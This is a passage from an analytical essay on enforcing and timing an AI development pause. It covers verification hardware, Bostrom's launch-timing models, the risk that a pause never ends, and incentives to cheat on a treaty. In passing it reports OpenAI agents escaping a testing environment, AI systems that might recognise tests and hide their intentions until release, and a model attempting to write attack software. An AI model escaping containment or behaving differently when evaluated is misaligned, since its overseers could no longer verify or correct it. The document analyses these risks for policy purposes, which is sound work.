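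Both methods can catch a company that lies about a job it has declared, but they would not find a job it had kept secret. To find undeclared jobs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world, which would record all the traffic so that both sides could check it later. The design is still schematic.

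Schneider-Joseph was looking for a way to recognise the dangerous uses of chips among all the harmless ones, and none of this provides it. The new methods help with narrower questions, such as whether a company trained a model the way it described. That may be enough for a ban that only limits training. If the ban also has to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research, someone still has to decide which research is forbidden and examine what people are doing.

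Another safeguard is to divide authority. Baker and colleagues are wary of equipment that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Bostrom similarly proposed that a surveillance system operate only with the permission of several independent groups, and give each official only the information they need. Chips could use cryptography to block a large training run until each party had approved it with a digital key. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has made a prototype. It is also unclear who would choose the keyholders, or what would happen if one didn't respond.

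Dividing authority between governments protects the governments from each other more than it protects their citizens. The draft treaty requires the United States and China to agree on major decisions, so neither could use the council to attack the other. But neither has much reason to object if the other uses chip inspections to harass dissidents at home, and the two could agree to mistreat a smaller country. Scher and colleagues suggest further limits on domestic powers, including narrow legal authority and transparency, but these depend on whether each government is willing to adopt them.

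Courts could help, and unlike most of the technical safeguards, they already exist. In many democracies, a judge can demand evidence before allowing a search and can order officials to stop an abuse. A law could require inspectors to get a warrant before reading the contents of a computing job, and let companies appeal against a shutdown. These protections would do little in a country whose courts obey its rulers. An international court could provide them instead only if the United States and China accepted its rulings.

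Even good courts might not be enough protection in the long run. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police can switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove, and a later government could use them however it liked. Some ways of enforcing an AI ban carry more of this risk than others. A new government could turn a network of informants against its critics within days, but power meters in data centres would be of little use for that.

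## What delay costs, and how long a pause should last

Even if enforcing a pause did no political damage, people would keep dying while it lasted. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom calculates how much risk it would make sense to accept to get those cures sooner.

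Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The surgery might kill the patient on the operating table. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small but adds up. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, whether a better surgeon may soon be available, and how much longer and better life would be afterwards. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence will still die, most within a few decades.

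The comparison counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future. The two views lead to very different answers about how long to wait.

### When the surgery is worth the risk

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

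Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The value of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life became both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

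These thresholds are so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. That is still above the 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe that Amodei has given, but far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares assign to it.

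In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom warns that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". That is only the risk above which launching no longer increases life expectancy, in a model that leaves out many important considerations. The model also compares launching immediately with never launching, but most people who want a pause expect it to end, so for them the question is how long to wait.

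### How waiting changes the answer

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the yearly chance of dying stays at 2.5% until the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed percentage each year. If P(t) is the risk that remains after t years, a launch at that time gives an expected

*(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁*

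years of life. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years they could have afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it succeeds. The table gives the wait that makes the total as large as possible.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
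| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader recalculated the figure and found the mistake.)

When safety research progresses very slowly, launching early is usually better, because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The wait is longest in between, when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but noticeably.

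Bostrom then changes the model to discount the future by 3% a year, since many people care less about a benefit the later it comes. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, while dying next year is still nearly as bad as before, so it is worth waiting longer for safety. He also changes the model to assume that life after the launch is twice as good, which gives people a reason to hurry.

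The third change allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Bostrom represents this attitude with the function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted amount of good life a person gets and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure in health economics research. The next table shows the results as he adds each change to the previous ones.

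| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero because the assumptions about people's preferences change, while the facts about AI stay the same. Launching at the best time can still leave a great deal of risk. In the bottom row, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 1.7 billion deaths.

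### Develop quickly, then pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a developer has built one but not released it, researchers can test it in confinement and use its abilities to help with their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" in the first months, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. People disagree about whether safety research depends this much on having stronger models.

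In one of his eight scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The yearly rate of progress then jumps to 70% for about four months, drops to 25% for the next year and to 5% for the following five years, and stays at 2% after that. With discounting, better life after the launch and risk aversion all included, the best pause once the system exists depends on how risky a launch would be today:

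- With a 5% risk, the pause lasts about four months.
- With a 20% risk, it lasts about nine months.
- With a 50% risk, it lasts 1.3 years, which is when the period of fast progress ends.
- With a 95% risk, it lasts five years.

Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how quickly to develop the system. In the same scenario with a 20% risk, the best plan is to build superintelligence immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which would reduce the risk to about 10% at his assumed rates of progress. If people instead let the five years pass and then paused for nine months, the risk would be about 9%, and the launch would come four and a half years later. The extra time lowers the risk only slightly because most of it comes before the period of fast progress.

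Bostrom advises developing AI quickly and then slowing down near the end, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would do nearly the reverse by stopping development well before anyone had a dangerous system. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, which is closer to Bostrom's plan but shorter than most of the pauses in Bostrom's tables.

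The plan requires a finished superintelligence to stay harmless until someone decides to release it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment in July 2026, and a much more capable system would be harder to confine. If it escaped during testing, the pause would be over and the full risk would arrive early. Bostrom acknowledges that developers might improve and release systems gradually, so there may be no single moment of launch. He thinks the same considerations would apply, but it would be harder to know when the period in which a pause is valuable had begun.

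Other changes in the world would also affect how long the best pause lasts. Nearly superintelligent systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the yearly death rate doubled once superintelligence became possible, the nine-month pause would shrink to about four months. If effective anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence and cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, the 1.3-year pause would lengthen to 6.3 years. Even a reliable promise of such medicine would be a reason to wait, because people could expect to live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch.

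### Why humanity can wait longer than individuals

A simplified calculation, not one of Bostrom's own, shows how much depends on whose survival counts. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk P₀, and t years of safety research would reduce that risk to P₀·e^(−kt). The background hazard m is the yearly chance of dying from something else. The calculation includes only the chance of reaching a successful launch, not the value of life before it.

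If the current risk is P, waiting one more year reduces it by about kP. The wait also brings a chance m of dying first, but that matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so its cost is m(1 − P). The best time to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal:

*kP = m(1 − P), which gives P = m/(k + m)*

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and k = 0.1, so the risk falls by roughly 10% a year. An individual with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying should want to launch when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20%, which takes about 9 years. For humanity as a whole, m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1%, the best time to launch is after about 39 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1%.

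| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The 39-year wait is best for humanity, but it is worse for the average person alive today than launching immediately. Slower research increases this conflict. If k were only 0.01, the best wait would be zero for individuals and about 170 years for humanity.

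Nine years is probably too short even for people alive today. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. A constant hazard of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, and Bostrom's basic model has the same problem. With a hazard of 0.8%, the best wait in this example is about 19 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait should be between 9 and 19 years.

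The best wait for humanity depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. If the yearly extinction risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the wait drops from 39 years to 17. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. A superintelligence could help with many of those other risks, such as engineered diseases, so a longer wait leaves people exposed to them for longer.

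Bostrom had argued for patience on impersonal grounds in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He accepted that delaying new technology does great harm, especially to people already alive. But he argued that for utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, even a slightly better chance of eventually settling all the galaxies within reach would outweigh that harm. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, for example, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of that time, which is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it.

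Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long pause, lists the assumptions behind this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). The argument assumes that two settled galaxies are exactly twice as good as one, and that happiness in the distant future is no less valuable than happiness now. It also assumes that people alive today are replaceable, so nothing would be lost if everyone died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took over. Finally, it assumes that the civilisation at the end of the delay would be as valuable as the one people could build now.

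Barnett finds this last assumption especially weak. People who worry that AI will have the wrong values think human values are fragile, and a million years of cultural and biological change could alter those values too. This is a good objection to a million-year delay, but it has much less force against a delay of 39 years, about half a lifetime.

The eighty-year delay that Bostrom considered in 2002 is close to an existential catastrophe on a person-affecting view, but it hardly matters on an impersonal view.

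### Objections to the comparison

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says he was shocked that Bostrom left future generations out of the paper, because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to draw attention to them. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". Policymakers might take the conclusions as advice, while Bostrom could say he had only worked out what one moral view implies.

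In the discussion, Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to examine the components separately. He notes that his earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same way. The 2026 paper also says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this applies only if future people don't count, so Häggström's worry about how others will read it is reasonable.

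Even people alive today care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the discussion that they want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom allows for concern about relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry for their parents'. Häggström replies that this covers only people who already exist, and he also cares about future people.

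Another reader tested how much this matters using Bostrom's basic model. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. Life expectancy changes so little over the first decade that even a mild concern for future generations can move the best date by ten years. The exact dates in Bostrom's tables therefore deserve much less attention than the general pattern.

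Bostrom and Oliver Habryka disagree about how much people care about posterity. Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out. He said governments clearly care about people who are not yet born, because they plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste to be safe for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on such projects, and often leave future generations with large debts. Both can be right, because people may give the future much less weight than the present and still think that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

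A footnote in the paper illustrates this difference. Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A reader noticed that the simple model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill just under 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years of life each. Almost everyone would find that horrifying, but a 97% chance of killing everybody seems even worse, since the survivors of the first launch could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to advance.

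People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky AI launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Many philosophers think policy should give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so is a reason to launch earlier. Some people think a life of about seventy years is complete, which would weaken the case for launching early. Bostrom suspects they are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

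But his models assume that everyone receives the new treatments. If only rich people or rich countries received them, the poor would face the same risk of extinction without benefiting, and the argument for hurrying on their behalf would fail.

**Consent.** Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if research had gone faster. But many people distinguish morally between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an old one. Participants in the discussion disagreed about how a pause fits this distinction. One described slower medical progress as a forgone benefit rather than a harm. Another compared a government that forcibly stops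 AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head.

**Outcomes worse than death.** Bostrom's models treat a failed launch as the end of life, with a value of zero from then on. One reader objected that AI might instead keep large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, especially if it obeyed a few powerful owners. Suppose a launch had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good. The highest acceptable chance of extinction would drop from 97% to about 87%. If those years were ten times as bad, it would drop to about 42%. These numbers are invented, but even a small chance of a very bad outcome can greatly weaken the case for an early launch. If a pause risked permanent tyranny, that risk would have to be counted in the same way.

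Bostrom's surgery comparison works best if superintelligence is the only way to extend life considerably. Several readers thought ordinary biotechnology might do so within a few decades, or that people could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived later. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for freezing and that research on ageing has been slow. He calculates the effect of better medicine without estimating how likely it is, so his results may overstate the case for haste.

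### Pauses that never end

All these calculations assume that someone ends the pause at the right time. Barnett doubts this would happen, citing the history of other moratoriums. Some ended fairly quickly, such as the one scientists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms). Others led to lasting bans. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958. Testing resumed in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. Many countries have moratoriums on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift them.

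In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He describes three ways this could happen. Governments might ban AI outright out of fear. They might make the rules so strict that development stopped in practice, as happened with American nuclear power. Or they might keep extending a pause that was meant to be short. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

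Barnett thinks that an AI pause would continue by default if companies had to prove their systems safe before it could end. He doubts that anyone could meet that standard within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change might also want to keep the pause after the original reason had gone. Governments could be even more reluctant to end it if they feared a sudden jump in AI's abilities afterward.

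Bostrom adds a psychological reason why officials might keep extending a pause. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute, and they could do the same with each new launch date. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors would then prefer the same. The risk falls during a pause, so the wait that Bostrom's model recommends gets shorter each year. One reader had worried that the model would recommend waiting forever, since it would count only the people alive each time someone ran it.

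Competition would probably prevent endless delay, because a rival would launch if the leader didn't. Bostrom is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Barnett illustrates the effect of competition with tax havens, which have survived governments' repeated attempts to close them because each country can gain by becoming one. The wealth that advanced AI could bring would tempt countries even more strongly to break a ban. So a treaty would probably need strict enforcement to last, which would also make it difficult to end.

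If a pause became permanent, people would lose the cures and wealth that AI could have brought, as well as its help against other dangers. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Other technology might reduce those dangers or create new ones.

Some of the damage might remain even if the pause ended. Barnett notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification, and suggests that a long period of strict control could have a similarly lasting effect on political culture. Over centuries, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural. He does not think a permanent halt is particularly likely, but he mentions it because many people support a pause to prevent existential catastrophes, and a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe.

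Barnett's examples show that temporary measures can become permanent, but they don't show how often this happens, since he did not count all the cases. Most of the lasting bans he lists cover things with little commercial value. Companies had no large market for cloned humans or above-ground nuclear tests, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. That demand would pressure governments to end a pause.

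Supporters of a pause replied to Barnett that a pause needn't be indefinite to be worthwhile, and that campaigning for one could lead to useful rules without a long halt. One supporter suggested that research could continue during a pause and that governments could allow particular kinds of AI once experts found them safe. Barnett says he is uncertain about brief pauses and opposes only long ones. As alternatives, he is sympathetic to requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and hold licences for powerful systems.

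### Expiry dates and conditions for resuming

With an expiry date, the pause would end unless governments renewed it. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that either the United States or China could keep in force indefinitely. If both instead had to agree to renew it every five years, either could end it by refusing.

An expiry date would remove one danger but create another, because an impatient government could restart the race on a known date even if safety research had achieved nothing. The date might also fail to end the pause. Germany's moratorium was supposed to last three months, but the government replaced it with something more permanent. A fixed term works best for a short pause with a specific purpose, such as testing a finished system, where people can judge at the end whether the pause achieved that purpose.

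Governments could also say in advance what must happen before development resumes. Scientists lifted the 1974 moratorium on most recombinant DNA work in 1975, after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Those rules required precautions that laboratories could take. But by Barnett's reasoning, nobody could prove that an AI will never cause a catastrophe, so a pause that required such proof would effectively be permanent.

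A model by Bostrom shows how conditions based on tests might work. In it, nobody initially knows how dangerous the new system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk would fail most of its tests. Systems with 10% and 20% risks would be hard to tell apart, because both would usually pass.

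The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. In the scenario where superintelligence is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where it is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15% to 17%.

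Bostrom imagines tests that are imprecise but not systematically misleading. A real system might recognise a test and behave well until its release, in which case a series of passes would be little evidence of safety. The results also matter only if someone is willing to act on them. A company that is losing money may be tempted to ignore a failure, while an agency whose existence depends on the pause may be tempted to prolong it even after a system passes. Giving the decision to a body with no stake in the outcome could help, as could publishing the tests before anyone knows the results.

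A pause could combine a deadline with conditions. It might end after two years unless independent evaluators reported that the system had failed specified tests, in which case the pause would continue for another fixed period. The negotiators would still have to decide how much risk was low enough, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed about the evidence. In the simplified example above, people who care only about those now alive would resume at a risk of 20%, while people who give equal weight to future generations would wait until it fell to 1%.

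## How a partial or broken ban could change who builds advanced AI

Even a pause with a sensible deadline and fair tests could make the world less safe if it stopped only some developers. A law might cover only one country. A treaty might leave out some states, or a member might break it in secret. If the developers who continued were less careful than those who stopped, the first superintelligence might be more dangerous than it would have been without a ban.

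The harm from this would depend on how much worse the remaining developers were and how much later they finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, a careless company's would have a 30% chance, and the careful company is 80% likely to finish first. The total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. A ban that stopped only the careful company would raise it to 30%. The ban might also slow the careless company, which would no longer have a leader to copy. If safety research cut the remaining risk by 10% a year and the careless company used the results, it would have to launch about seven years later to bring the risk back to 14%. If the careless company's risk were only 15%, the total before the ban would be 11%, and a delay of about three years would be enough to return to it.

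People who think present methods would almost certainly fail in anyone's hands have less reason to worry that a ban might push out careful developers. If the careful company's risk is 95% and the careless company's is 99%, losing the careful one makes little difference, and any delay is welcome. The objection is strongest for people who think careful developers would probably succeed.

### Who would carry on

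Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that people should judge the pause governments would probably adopt, not an ideal one that binds every country able to develop powerful AI. Belrose thinks an ideal pause is very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by staying out or cheating, and some governments will never accept that alignment is as hard as pessimists believe. A pause might even create new competitors, since governments that had been behind would see a chance to get ahead. Belrose expects the researchers least concerned about safety to join them first.

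Progress in those countries would also limit how long the pause could last. Once those countries began to catch up, the ones that had paused would come under pressure to lift their restrictions quickly, which could cause a sudden jump in capability. Belrose admits that parts of this forecast are probably wrong and does not put probabilities on them.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have liked the whole world to pause, but he had a similar worry about badly written rules. If a rule has enough loopholes, companies can choose whether to obey it. The people most concerned about the danger might then leave AI development while the least concerned raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

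Karnofsky still thought some partial pauses would be worthwhile. He tentatively favoured an American law against training models beyond the state of the art, even with weak enforcement and no agreement abroad, if it had broad public support. Such a law might convince other countries that the danger was real. He thought it would be bad to have an executive order that was patchily enforced and that the next administration would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgment, but together they suggest that a pause in one country is more useful if it persuades others to follow.

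Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first, and he also hopes to influence others by continuing to develop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he wants AI companies to compete on safety. He believes that rivals copy safety practices that attract good staff, and that the leading company has the most influence of this kind. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He heads a leading AI company, so he has an obvious interest in concluding that careful companies should continue.

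There is some evidence that the developers who carried on would take fewer precautions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' testing institutes of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack software or break into a simulated company network. But refusing to help a hacker is different from being aligned, and the agents that escaped from their testing environment in July 2026 belonged to an American company.

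Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. A slightly better model would not automatically give China military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control its own systems.

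### Work that moves out of sight

Governments might exempt their armed forces from a ban, or use them to evade it. The AI research that continued would then be the research outsiders know least about. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it, which they could not have done for a secret military model.

A Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) shows how little is known about such work. Reporters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The article calls this a "rare glimpse", and the reporters got it only because the researchers had published. A government hiding a violation of a ban would have good reason to forbid publication.

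Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. Outside researchers could not test the system, and an employee who reported a fault might face prosecution for revealing state secrets. If several countries built military systems in secret, they might produce powerful AIs designed to fight one another, and conflict between AIs could cause vast suffering.

### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows when a government would want to break a ban. Let C be the value it places on a world in which everyone complies, and W the value of building superintelligence alone and winning. Suppose it thinks its secret project would cause a catastrophe with probability *d*, and counts a catastrophe as zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)W on average, so it pays when

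*(1 − d)W > C, or d < 1 − C/W*

If compliance is worth half as much as winning, the threshold is 50%. A government that put the risk at 30% would cheat, and one that put it at 60% would comply even if nobody could catch it cheating. If compliance were worth 90% as much as winning, the threshold would fall to 10%. That is a reason to promise every member a share of the benefits when development resumes.

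If winning were worth ten times as much as complying, the threshold would be 90%. A contributor to Anima Labs known as antra takes roughly this view in the dialogue *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, calling the reward for breaking a pause "insanely large" for anyone who wants power. Antra doubts that a ban on training new models could last more than three or four years before someone broke it.

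Inspections change the calculation. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, and sanctions then leave the cheat with an outcome worth S. Cheating pays when

*(1 − p)(1 − d)W + pS > C*

The table uses W = 100, C = 50 and S = 20.

| Government's estimate of the risk of catastrophe | Share of cheats inspectors must catch to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
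| 50% or more | None |

If governments fear the technology, a ban can therefore rely on much less inspection. This supports a reply to Belrose that governments would agree to a strict ban only once they were convinced of the danger. They would then have much less reason to cheat, because their own people would die in the catastrophe too. Today's governments would not sign such a treaty, so it is misleading to ask whether they would obey it.

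But a government might sign just to hold back its rivals, and a new leader might not share the old one's fears. Leaders could also believe that AI is dangerous in general but trust their own scientists to handle it safely. The chance of cheating depends on the most optimistic government's view, not the average view. If ten countries put the risk at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the average is 50%, but five of the estimates are below the 50% threshold. The country that thinks the risk is 5% has the strongest reason to cheat, and it would probably take the fewest precautions.

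Suspicion can also undo the effect of shared fear. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 20, and a government becomes certain that a rival is cheating. If it keeps complying and the rival's system works, it gets 20. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it can expect 60. Both figures must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If that chance is the same either way, the government does better by racing no matter how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Even if joining raised the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 80%, racing would be worth 12 (0.2 × 60) and complying 10 (0.5 × 20).

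Inspectors are useful even when every government is afraid of superintelligence, because they can reassure each one that the others are complying. They have to be good enough that a government can believe a report that its rival is not cheating, but they don't have to catch every small violation.

### What earlier bans achieved

**Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union helped bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975 while secretly expanding its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and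 President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The convention had no inspectors, so this case shows how little a signature can mean without verification. It also shows the problem of suspicion, since some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, as an accident in a secret AI project might kill citizens of the country running it.

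The data centres that train leading AI models are harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which can look much like a vaccine factory. But a secret AI would be more useful than a secret germ weapon. A weapon of mass destruction has few everyday uses, and it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Antra points out that AI gives its owner power and other benefits even in secret.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal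 in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

This record shows that a ban can hold back most countries for decades even if a few get around it. Whether that would be good enough for AI depends on how many failures the world can survive. Other countries have deterred North Korea from using its bombs, but if a single superintelligence could take control of the world, one successful violation might be enough for catastrophe. The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, whereas people who think nobody can control a superintelligence would not want any country to have one.

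Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed cloned human baby. National bans on human cloning have no international inspectors, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration on the subject isn't binding.

Advanced AI would tempt people to break a ban far more than human cloning does. The ban on human cloning has been easy to keep because few people want to break it. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would horrify nearly everyone. There is also little to gain from a cloned child, so W would be barely greater than C in the calculation above, and even a tiny risk of disgrace would deter a cheat.

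### How far behind the rivals are

American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. The American testing centre CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, to be about eight months behind in April 2026.

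Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months and eight points on its index. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would be about seven months of progress. The lag may be as short as four months partly because the leaders have been moving so fast lately.

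Open models have been catching up with closed ones at hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British government estimate that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, made the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading American models on one set of coding tests, and Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world for general intelligence. It did much worse when UK AISI and CAISI tested its ability to attack computer systems. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control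 of the target program, while the best models did so in 20. A rival can therefore be almost level in everyday use but well behind in abilities that matter to a military.

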